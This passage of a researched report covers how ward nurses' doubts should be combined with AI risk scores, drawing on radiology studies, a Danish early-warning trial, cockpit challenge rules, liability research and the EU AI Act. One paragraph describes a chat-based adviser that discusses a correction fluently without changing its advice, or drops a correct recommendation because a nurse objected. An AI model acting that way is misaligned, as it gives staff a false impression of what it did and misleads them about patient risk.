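| High score (43% risk) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 2 |
| All | 28 of 50 (56%) | 114 of 1,020 (11%) | 5 |

The overall ratio is 5 mainly because nurses worry more often about patients with high scores, who also deteriorate more often. Among patients with the same score, the ratio is only 2. The ratio of 2 is the one to use, because multiplying by 5 would count a fast pulse twice, once in the score and again through the nurse's worry about it. The test for private information described earlier is in effect a test of whether this ratio differs from 1. For a patient at 2%, doubling the odds gives 2 to 49, a risk of about 4%, and the ward would not order the check.

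The mistake would lead the ward to make more needless checks than it could justify. If the ward checked all 102 low-scoring patients who worried a nurse, it would catch four deteriorations and make 98 needless checks. A 5% threshold implies that catching one deterioration is worth 19 needless checks, so catching four would justify only 76.

A lack of worry changes the estimate even less. In the example, nurses were not worried about 898 low-scoring patients, and 16 of those patients deteriorated, so "no concerns" lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.8%.

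### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

Few operators will do this arithmetic, so it matters how well they combine their doubt with the model's estimate by instinct. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would treat or follow up. The average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists served as the correct answer.

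Most participants saw each patient only once. To find out how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of a given patient, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam assess the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it.

The AI, an academic model published in 2019, used only the image. Its area under the curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided opinions in a regression, the area under the curve rose to 0.88. The radiologists' opinions therefore added useful information to the AI's predictions.

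The radiologists did not achieve that gain themselves. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4%. Before starting, they had seen data on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, so they had some basis for judging it. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

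The average combines opposite effects. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worsened them when its probabilities were in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with a weight on each source:

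log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(AI's likelihood ratio).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's prediction (b = d = 1), counting only what the prediction adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI a weight of 0.26, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

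Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only this mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, and so never does worse than without the AI. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A model that included this second mistake fitted their answers far better than models that allowed for the overlap. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but got the same result when they included more abnormalities.

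Ignoring the overlap can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain kind of shadow on the lung. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% probability that the shadow is real, while the AI estimates 30%. Since 30% is well above the 10% average, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident that the shadow is real. But if it were real, the AI would usually have given a higher figure for an image that looked so suspicious, so the radiologist should become less confident.

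The researchers estimated that radiologists who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 21.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' answers 4.3 percentage points further from the correct one. In another 24.7%, where ignoring the overlap should have done no harm, it moved them 11.1 points closer. In the remaining 53.8%, where theory could not predict the effect, it moved them 3.3 points further away. The three effects, weighted by how common they were, cancel out almost exactly.

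A nurse who sees a green score faces the same problem in reverse. If the man's normal pulse reassures her, and a score based largely on that pulse reassures her further, she has counted the pulse twice.

### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its prediction alone was more accurate than the assessment of a radiologist who had seen it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, and better still if they did not see its prediction. The best policy would therefore give most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist.

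How many cases the AI and the radiologists should each decide depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers put a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For one type of abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's help. The most accurate division of cases would reduce errors and save about $5 of a radiologist's time per patient, compared with having radiologists read everything. If radiologists could correctly combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment, they should use the AI in many more cases.

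In a follow-up on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) were more favorable to showing people the AI's output. They found that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the rest along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. People also gave the AI's prediction little weight, which the researchers attributed more to overconfidence in their own judgment than to distrust of the AI.

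This division of labour fits the surgical ward poorly. It assigns cases by the AI's prediction alone, so a confidently low score would remove the nurse from the decision about a patient whose chart doesn't show that their steroids were stopped. The radiologists' private information, a clinical history, reduced their error by only 4%, but a nurse at the bedside may have much more. It makes more sense to keep the two judgments separate and have the system combine them, as the researchers' regression did. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast for the same purpose.

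A formula may become less accurate if people change their answers once they know that a system will combine them with its own estimate. Agarwal and colleagues mention this problem but leave it for later work. A nurse who learns that the system discounts her worries could start to enter 4 where she used to enter 3. The formula would then give her worries too much weight until the ward updated it.

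### Using the same weight every time

The radiologists' average weight of 0.26 does not show whether they gave the AI less weight when they had better information of their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in the demand-forecasting experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to keep the weight constant, which is the naïve advice weighting described earlier.

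Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a shop manager expects 140. In one case, the manager knows about an upcoming festival that isn't in the algorithm's data. In another, the manager knows nothing extra and is a poor forecaster. A manager who always splits the difference will order 120 both times, but the right order is close to 140 in the first case and 100 in the second.

No single weight can fix this, so telling people to trust the algorithm more (or less) would improve some decisions and worsen others. The researchers' most successful remedy therefore discouraged averaging and encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. On the ward, a nurse who has heard about the steroids would move the score as far as that fact justifies, but would leave it alone if they knew nothing beyond the chart.

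Without such guidance, many operators who have the final say will probably use it badly. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which many judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations.

### Letting nurses adjust the score in Denmark

Hospitals in eastern Denmark have tested a system in which nurses adjust the score themselves. They already used the National Early Warning Score, which gives each patient 0 to 20 points based on heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen level, consciousness and whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The total determines how soon staff must check the patient again and when they must call a doctor. The Individual Early Warning Score starts from the same total but lets nursing staff change it. Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues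 (2020), in *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment*, set out its rules:

- After recording the vital signs, the nurse can take away up to 4 points or add up to 6.
- An adjustment of 0 means that she accepts the score, and a warning appears if she leaves the field blank.
- She can draw on her impression of the patient, her knowledge of the illness, and the concerns of the patient or relatives.
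- Any member of the nursing staff can make an adjustment, though some wards required a discussion with a doctor or the agreement of two experienced nurses.

Adding points to a score is roughly like multiplying the odds, so a limit of 6 points also limits how far a worry can shift them. Experts on the steering committee set the limits through discussion, not from data on how often such adjustments prove right. The rules also don't prevent double counting. A nurse can add two points because a patient's heart is racing, even though the score already includes heart rate.

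In a two-week test on eight wards, staff lowered 876 of 4,585 scores (19%) and raised only 116 (2.5%). They therefore used the system mostly to express doubts about alarms, and seldom about reassuring scores. The researchers had expected adjustments to lower scores overall, and hoped that patients would need fewer routine checks as a result.

The full trial randomly assigned eight hospitals to start with either the adjustable or the standard score and to switch halfway through. *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 90,964 patients who stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours.

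| | Adjustable score | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Scorings per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

The researchers wanted to show that the adjustable score was not much worse, and they narrowly succeeded. They had decided to tolerate up to 0.5 percentage points of extra deaths. The estimated difference was 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48. The data are therefore compatible with no harm, but also with about one extra death per 210 patients. The benefit was that staff took one fewer set of measurements per patient about every 25 days.

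Among surgical patients, deaths within 30 days were higher with the adjustable score, and Nielsen and colleagues advise caution in using it for these patients. Subgroup results like this often arise by chance, especially when a trial examines many subgroups. Deaths may have been higher because nurses lowered some scores that were rightly high, but the death rates alone cannot confirm this. Deaths were also higher in hospitals that used the adjustable score in autumn and winter, which the researchers attributed to the season.

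The trial also didn't compare nurses' adjustments with no adjustments at all, because both groups had some way to tailor the score. Under the standard score, doctors could set different acceptable values for a patient whose vital signs were always unusual.

Nurses valued being able to raise a score. In focus groups with 45 of them, reported in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021), nurses said an adjustment was an easy and safe way to pass on a concern when there was no time for a proper handover. It could also help with doctors, who sometimes took a high score more seriously than a nurse's concern. One nurse explained that, with a score of 2, a problem "does not sound as dangerous as if the score was 6". But nurses also feared making mistakes when they adjusted a score, and said the system caused stress if they doubted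 a colleague's adjustments.

There was some reason to doubt the scores. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, spent 180 hours observing 32 nurses and found that busy nurses sometimes delegated the risk assessment to students or healthcare assistants. The scores give a student's assessment the same weight as one by a nurse with 20 years on the ward.

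A hospital that adopts this approach should make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. Any nurse should be able to raise a score, because that usually leads to an extra check. Lowering one removes a check or a call to a doctor, so a second experienced person should agree. The system should also display the original score next to the adjusted one, so that a doctor can see how much the nurse changed it. No trial has tested this combination. Aarhus University plans a trial of an adjustable score for children in its *Individual Paediatric Early Warning System (I-PEWS)* project, after studying which signs worry nurses and which high scores do not.

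### Estimating what a worry is worth

Instead of leaving the limits to a committee, a ward can estimate the remaining likelihood ratio from its records:

1. Collect past cases in which a nurse recorded whether she was worried before she saw the score.
2. Sort the patients into bands with similar scores.
3. In each band, divide the nurses' sensitivity by their false-alarm rate.

A logistic regression can do this with exact scores instead of bands. It starts from the log of the model's odds and adds one constant, r, if the nurse was worried and another, s, if she was not. The remaining likelihood ratio is e^r for a worry and e^s for no worry. This works only if the model's estimates are accurate, so that about 2% of the patients it rates at 2% do deteriorate. It also assumes that a worry carries the same weight at every score, which the bands can help check.

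It is tempting to go further and calculate a separate ratio for each nurse, since some are surely better judges than others. The difficulty is that deterioration is rare among low-risk patients. Suppose one nurse has assessed 200 patients at 2% risk, and four of them deteriorated. She was worried about two of the four and about 20 of the 196 who stayed well, so her ratio is

50% ÷ 10.2% = 4.9.

The likelihood ratio would be 7.4 if she had been worried about one more of the four, and 2.5 if she had been worried about one fewer. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 14. For a patient with a 2% risk, the risk after she voices a worry could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

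Luck will also make equally perceptive nurses look very different. If 32 nurses each have a 50% chance of sensing any given deterioration, and each has looked after four patients who deteriorated, then on average two of the nurses will have caught all four and two will have caught none. A ward that trusted these records would listen to the first pair and ignore the second.

The usual remedy is to move each person's figure towards the group's, and to move it further when the record is short. Agarwal and colleagues did this when they compared their radiologists' accuracy. Three of the 227 still came out worse than random guessing, which the researchers attribute to small samples.

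For the nurse with a ratio of 4.9, suppose the ward's overall remaining ratio is 2. The weight on her own record is

t² ÷ (t² + u²),

where t is the typical true difference between nurses and u is the uncertainty in her figure, both measured on the log scale. Her record gives u = 0.54. If nurses typically differ by a factor of about 1.35, then t = 0.3 and the weight is 23%. Moving 23% of the way from log 2 to log 4.9 gives a ratio of about 2.5. Her worry would raise a patient's risk from 2% to 4.8%, just below the threshold for a check, whereas her own record alone would have raised it to 9%.

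A nurse would need to assess about 2,000 low-risk patients before 40 of them had deteriorated, so most wards should use one ratio for everyone, or perhaps one for experienced nurses and one for new ones. A ward with no records can start with a fixed rule, such as taking another set of observations after any worry, and keep the nurses' answers. It should estimate the ratio again whenever the hospital updates the model, because nurses' worry adds less information if the model starts to use a sign they were reacting to.

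## Set rules for what follows a voiced doubt: lessons from the cockpit

A simple rule, such as taking another set of observations after any worry, leaves open what to do if the new readings are normal but the nurse is still uneasy, or if the doctor she calls sees the green score and decides not to come. Airlines have worked on a similar problem for more than forty years, because a junior pilot may notice a mistake when a senior pilot has the final say.

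### Two meanings of "challenge"

Pilots use the word "challenge" for two different things. In a checklist procedure called challenge and response, one pilot reads out an item, such as the flap setting, and the other checks it and replies. Both pilots know the correct reply in advance. A pilot also challenges a colleague by questioning their actions, for instance by pointing out that the aircraft is too low. This second kind of challenge has no script, and it implies that the other pilot has made a mistake.

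A screen that reads "Low risk, next observations in four hours. Confirm?" works like a checklist item, because it prompts the operator to give the expected reply. The rest of this comparison is about the second kind of challenge.

### What accident records can and cannot show

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied such challenges in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, all of which it had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, the unchallenged mistake was a cause of the accident, and in another 12 it contributed.

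Bad decisions were especially likely to go unchallenged. They made up 22% of the crews' original mistakes but 40% of the unchallenged mistakes, and most of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act. A typical example is a captain who continues a poor approach instead of going around (breaking off the landing and climbing to try again). The NTSB suggests that a first officer (the junior pilot) has no obvious moment to speak up about something the captain is not doing, and may wait, hoping the captain will soon do it.

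A four-hour gap between observations creates the same difficulty, because nothing during it prompts the nurse to object. Airlines deal with this by setting checkpoints. At 500 feet above the ground, for example, the crew should abandon the landing and go around if speed or rate of descent is outside stated limits. A ward could require staff to settle any open doubt before they observe a patient less often or send the patient home.

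The study cannot show how often challenges succeed. When a first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the mistake, there is usually no accident, so the flight never enters the sample. The investigators also could not tell whether a first officer had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. Asking about doubts would help mainly when the first officer had noticed the mistake.

Rank may be part of the explanation. Captains and first officers normally take turns at flying, yet the captain was at the controls in more than 80% of these accidents. *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) found that the captain was flying in 71% of 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. That share rose over the period, even though teamwork training had been mandatory since 1995. Becker and Ayton think that first officers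 find it hard to challenge a captain who is flying, and that captains become overloaded when they fly and command at once.

Another possibility is that captains take over when conditions are bad. Becker and Ayton therefore counted the first officer as flying whenever the captain had taken the controls partway through a flight. By that count, the captain was still flying in 58% of events. They also looked at 30 collisions with birds or other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying, and the captain was flying in 14 of them. Captains may still choose the harder flights from the start, and neither check would reveal that.

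### When someone does speak

In *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed 172 cockpit recordings from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone had voiced a safety concern in all but two, so silence may not be the main problem. The recordings differed in how others responded over the next few turns of conversation.

This is compatible with the NTSB study, because a crew can talk about a hazard without challenging the decision that leads to the crash. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida jet took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. According to the transcript in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, the first officer had remarked on the ice several times and suggested checking the wings again. The captain answered that they would be leaving in a minute. As they accelerated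 down the runway, the first officer said of the engine readings, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain told him they were fine. The first officer disagreed, then said, "Ah, maybe it is."

He had voiced his doubt repeatedly, but nobody had to do anything about it. The recordings in the 2021 study also come only from accidents, so they leave out the concerns that crews heard and acted on. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, looked more closely at responses to concerns in 45 transcripts. They concluded that engaging with a concern helps a crew reach a shared, accurate view of the danger, and so may prevent an accident.

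On the ward, then, collecting the nurse's doubt is only half of the design. If her answer goes into a field that no doctor has to read, she is in much the same position as the first officer.

### Hints, commands and what pilots say works

The Air Florida first officer mostly hinted, and experiments suggest this is usual. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu gave American airline pilots written descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot, who was flying, had made a mistake, and asked them to write exactly what they would say to get the mistake corrected. In Fischer's analysis of 63 captains and 81 first officers, commands made up 36% of the captains' requests and 10% of the first officers'. Strong hints, which state a problem or a goal without saying what to do, made up 11% of the captains' requests and 27% of the first officers'.

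Greater danger did not change this much. *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) reports that first officers used statements of shared obligation four times as often in high-risk incidents, but still only 16% of the time, and that hints remained their most common choice. Women and men of the same rank were about equally direct.

Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 other pilots how well each kind of wording would get them to act while keeping a good atmosphere in the cockpit. The ward versions in the table are invented.

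| Wording | Cockpit example | Ward version |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Come and see him now." |
| Shared obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "I think we need to examine him before midnight." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to see him tonight." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "He's gone very quiet." |
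| Asking permission | "You want me to ask for clearance to deviate around this weather?" | "Would you like me to repeat his observations?" |

Captains rated first officers' statements of obligation, preferences and hints as significantly more effective than their commands or requests for permission. First officers also preferred captains to use statements of obligation, which pilots rated above commands even in high-risk incidents. Adding a reason made any wording more effective without making it seem less direct to pilots.

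The high rating for hints may not hold in a real cockpit, because these pilots read the hint on paper next to a description of the problem and could hardly miss its meaning. When the linguist Charlotte Linde analysed real cockpit conversations in 1988, she found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect. The ratings better support stating an obligation and a reason, since that wording also makes clear what the speaker wants.

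An adviser that passes a nurse's doubt to a doctor can use the same form: "Nurse Okafor thinks we need to examine him before midnight, because he has become quiet and has stopped his steroids." Naming the nurse matters too, because senior members in the Korean experiment on AI dissent described earlier tended to dismiss objections that appeared to come from a machine.

### Graded assertion and the two-challenge rule

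Graded assertion is a method for making a doubt steadily more direct until someone responds to it. It lets a person start politely without getting stuck at a hint. A common version has four steps, known as PACE:

1. Probe: "Have you seen how quiet he is this evening?"
2. Alert: "I'm worried that he's deteriorating, even though his score is low."
3. Challenge: "We need to examine him now. If we wait four hours, we could miss a leak."
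4. Emergency: "I'm calling the emergency team."

The speaker moves to the next step only if the response to the last one was inadequate, but can skip steps when the danger is immediate.

Airlines developed the two-challenge rule for subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot has stopped functioning properly but still looks normal. Under the United Airlines version, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (1988), crew members should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken communications, or to one if the aircraft has departed significantly from a standard procedure or flight profile. Most flight managers added that the other pilot should take control if safety is about to be compromised.

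In an example from Flying magazine's *The Human Factor*, the aircraft sinks below its proper path and the monitoring pilot says, "Half-dot low and increasing." The flying pilot should say "Correcting" and then correct the path. If two such calls bring no proper response, the monitoring pilot takes over. Before this rule, according to the magazine, research and accidents had shown that about a quarter of copilots would let a captain who was incapacitated, but not obviously so, continue even a wildly unstable approach.

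Pilots can do much better than that. In simulator tests described in the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, the second pilot successfully took control in 399 of every 400 incapacitations that did not coincide with another major failure. But the two figures measure different things, since a copilot may let a bad approach go on too long and still prevent a crash.

The rule is hardest to apply when the other person keeps talking. In 2011, First Air flight 6560 crashed in the Canadian Arctic after the first officer repeatedly warned the captain that they were off course. The captain answered and kept working the controls, so the first officer probably did not see him as incapacitated. Even a fluent answer fails the test if it doesn't deal with the problem.

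Hospitals have adopted the rule with some changes. The version from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, works as follows:

1. A team member who gets no adequate answer voices the concern at least twice.
2. The person challenged has a duty to acknowledge it.
3. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the challenger goes to a supervisor, and further up if necessary, and tells the whole team.
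4. Anyone who discovers an essential safety breach can "stop the line", which halts the work until the team has resolved it.

AHRQ recommends keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm. In its example, a woman in a care home returns from having a tooth removed, and the nurse tells her aide that she needs soft food. The kitchen worker brings an ordinary meal and points out that her menu card lists a "regular diet". The aide explains about the tooth, and the kitchen worker takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. The card was out of date, and the aide had private information, as the ward nurse does when she knows about the steroids.

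Taking over is more controversial in medicine than in a cockpit. KevinMD (2013) notes the debate over whether a trainee may ever take control from a supervising doctor and suggests calling in another senior person instead.

### Whether training makes people speak up

Controlled studies give only modest support to teaching these techniques. The most discouraging is *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016), which randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston to a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthesiologist each gave the participant a reason to object. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more in any of the three situations. Only about a quarter of all participants challenged the other anaesthesiologist.

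With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But the obstacles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions, and practising a phrase does little about any of these.

Trainees may benefit more. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor with residents who had only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. The test came shortly after the training, so the result does not show whether they would challenge a real supervisor months later.

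O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 attempts to make health workers more willing to speak up and found mixed results. An earlier workshop for anaesthesiologists improved their behaviour, but they had been told to expect chances to practise speaking up. Videos in which senior doctors recalled their difficulties as interns had no significant effect on how interns behaved. In another study, nurses watched senior staff say that they expected and supported speaking up, and then made action plans. The nurses' scores improved while a control group's did not, but the measures included a survey and lists of the nurses' own behaviour. O’Donovan and McAuliffe doubt that education alone can change such deeply rooted habits.

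Evidence from aviation is no stronger. *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training* (Perkins, 2024) found, using data from 1,600 pilots at an American airline, that a lecture-based course made pilots value interpersonal skills more. That is a change in opinion, and it may not last. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, has warned that attitudes tend to revert after initial teamwork training unless pilots have regular refreshers.

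Practice with realistic mistakes seems more promising than lectures, although no controlled study has tested it. US Airways instructors occasionally introduced subtle faults in the simulator, such as an autopilot that failed to level off. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) reports that pilots usually missed the first faults but understood the importance of monitoring by about the third session. A hospital could do the same with wrong recommendations about simulated patients.

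A ward can remove some of the obstacles to speaking up by guaranteeing a small response to every doubt. The nurse then doesn't need to be certain, confront anyone or have a good phrase ready. Wards should not rely on courage or a half-day course instead.

### Rules for the surgical ward

The cockpit rules suggest four levels of response. The time limits are only examples, and each ward would have to set its own.

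| Response | When it applies | What happens | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | The nurse states any doubt | Staff repeat the observations within 30 minutes | The nurse, if she is no longer worried |
| Second person | She is still worried, or nobody has done the recheck in time | A doctor or senior nurse comes to the bedside within 30 minutes | The person who examined the patient, after answering her concern |
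| Hold | The doubt is about a step that is hard to undo, such as sending the patient home | The step waits | A clinician who has seen the patient and dealt with the doubt |
| Emergency call | Waiting could cause serious harm | The nurse calls the emergency team at once | The team leader at the bedside |

Starting with a recheck keeps doctors from having to answer every false alarm. In the earlier example, nurses voiced doubts about 110 of 1,000 low-risk patients, and 12 of the 110 deteriorated. Suppose that after the recheck they are still worried about 10 of those 12 and 20 of the 98 who will stay well. A doctor then sees 30 patients instead of 110, and the share who will deteriorate rises from 11% to

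10 ÷ 30 = 33%.

But the recheck has falsely reassured the nurses about two patients, so a patient with normal readings should not go straight back on the four-hour schedule. An extra check an hour or two later would give the staff another chance to catch both.

**Holds.** A hold is only as safe as what happens during it. The cockpit rule works partly because going around is a normal manoeuvre that pilots practise, and is nearly always safer than a bad landing. On the ward, the equivalent is to observe the patient frequently until someone has settled the doubt. Some recommendations have no safe fallback. If the adviser recommends antibiotics for suspected sepsis and the nurse suspects something else, waiting could be more dangerous than treating. Treatment should then go ahead while a second person considers her doubt, unless she is worried about the drug itself, for example because of an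 allergy. Similarly, an intelligence unit with a deadline can send its report on time with the analyst's objection attached.

**Release.** The adviser should never be able to release a hold. If it recalculates the risk from the same inputs, it will only repeat its first answer. If the nurse enters the fact about the steroids, a new estimate may be useful, but a person still has to decide whether it answers her doubt. A doctor should not be able to clear the hold from an office either. Whoever releases it should write her a one-sentence reply, so that she gets the acknowledgement AHRQ's rule requires and knows whether to escalate.

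The two-challenge rule can also apply to the adviser. If staff have corrected the same fact twice and the recommendation still doesn't take it into account, they should stop using the adviser for that patient and report the fault. Staff should be especially careful with a chat-based adviser, because it can discuss the correction fluently without changing the recommendation. It can also abandon a correct recommendation because the nurse objected. So neither its agreement nor its disagreement should end a hold.

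The ward should decide in advance which actions a nurse may take on a doubt alone when time is short. These should be actions that do little harm if she is wrong, such as calling the emergency team or pausing a non-essential infusion. The system should let her act without typing anything or waiting for a reply, and she can record her reason afterwards. If a deadline passes without a reply, the system should contact the next person on the list.

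### Where a ward differs from a cockpit

An AI adviser has no rank, and it cannot take offence or give a nurse a poor evaluation. Much of what makes first officers hint at their doubts instead of stating them therefore does not apply when a nurse responds to an AI adviser. Some operators may find it easier to contradict a machine than a captain.

Yet a machine can have authority without rank. The hospital bought it, its score may be part of official policy, and its developers may have shown that it is more accurate than the average nurse. If the consultant relies on it, a nurse who questions the score is also challenging the consultant. A first officer at least knows that the rules may support them. "Half-dot low" refers to a limit that both pilots have learned, but a nurse who thinks a patient is too quiet has no instrument that shows how quiet the patient should be.

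A challenge also succeeds differently on the ward than in the cockpit. A captain who hears a warning can look again and notice the mistake, but a model with no data on the man's colour cannot look at him, so the challenge has to reach another person. This is the main reason to spend more effort on the steps after the doubt than on getting the nurse and the adviser to discuss it.

### Protect the person who speaks up

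Fear of repercussions was among the obstacles the Boston anaesthesiologists mentioned most often. Aviation reduces this fear with confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds but NASA runs. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

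These reports have led to changes in procedure. NASA researchers studied 200 that involved poor monitoring. Sumwalt and colleagues write that about three-quarters of the monitoring errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending or approaching, and 30% happened while a pilot was programming the flight computer. US Airways responded by moving non-essential tasks to quieter parts of the flight.

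A doubt about a patient cannot be anonymous, because someone has to come to the bedside and ask the nurse what she saw. But the hospital can promise not to discipline anyone for a doubt voiced in good faith, even if it proves to be a false alarm. It can also add a confidential channel for reporting what happened next, such as a doctor ignoring two calls. People outside the ward's management should run this channel, just as NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects pilots' confidential safety reports.

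A stored doubt can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care were at lower risk of being held liable than those who rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no similar protection. Fear of liability could therefore discourage an operator from overriding ordinary advice. The nurse's position is safer because her doubt usually adds a check rather than replacing one treatment with another.

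In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), participants judged cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged it, compared with 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the 73% to 49%. The participants were online volunteers who read short summaries, without the lawyers, expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial. The result is still a good reason to store the adviser's known error rate and what the operator had noticed alongside each recommendation. The hospital should also expect the record to count against it if a nurse voiced a doubt and nobody came.

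The European Union's AI Act will give operators some support. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ward adviser would normally count as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security, so it would not help most intelligence analysts.

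Under the Act's original timetable, the oversight duty applies to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. Either way, the duty does not yet bind a hospital using such a device in December 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, the original date was August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, so users of these systems should check which date applies to them.

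Article 14 lets the nurse reject the score, but it does not require the system to ask about her doubts or anyone to come when she voices one. A hospital could comply with an override button and a trained nurse, but it would still have to write its own rules for rechecks, holds and replies.

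## Choose which cases deserve a question

The ward has rules for handling the doubts nurses voice, but it still has to decide when the system should ask about them. If the system asked about every four-hour schedule, a nurse with 12 patients would get 36 questions in a 12-hour shift. Nearly all would concern patients who are fine, and she would probably soon start typing "no concerns" without thinking about the patient.

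### What happens when a system always asks

Hospitals have long experienced this with electronic drug alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, wrong doses and similar problems. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites an older finding by van der Sijs and colleagues that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates can exceed 90%, and clinicians can get so used to overriding alerts that they miss the ones that matter.

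Gentle prompts may be the least effective. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on about 124,000 alerts at one specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the gap can't be due entirely to the strength of the prompt.

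Many alerts are wrong, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. But some alerts concerned painkillers that the patient had already taken without trouble, so dismissing them may have been sensible. The study suggests letting clinicians "snooze" such an alert for a year.

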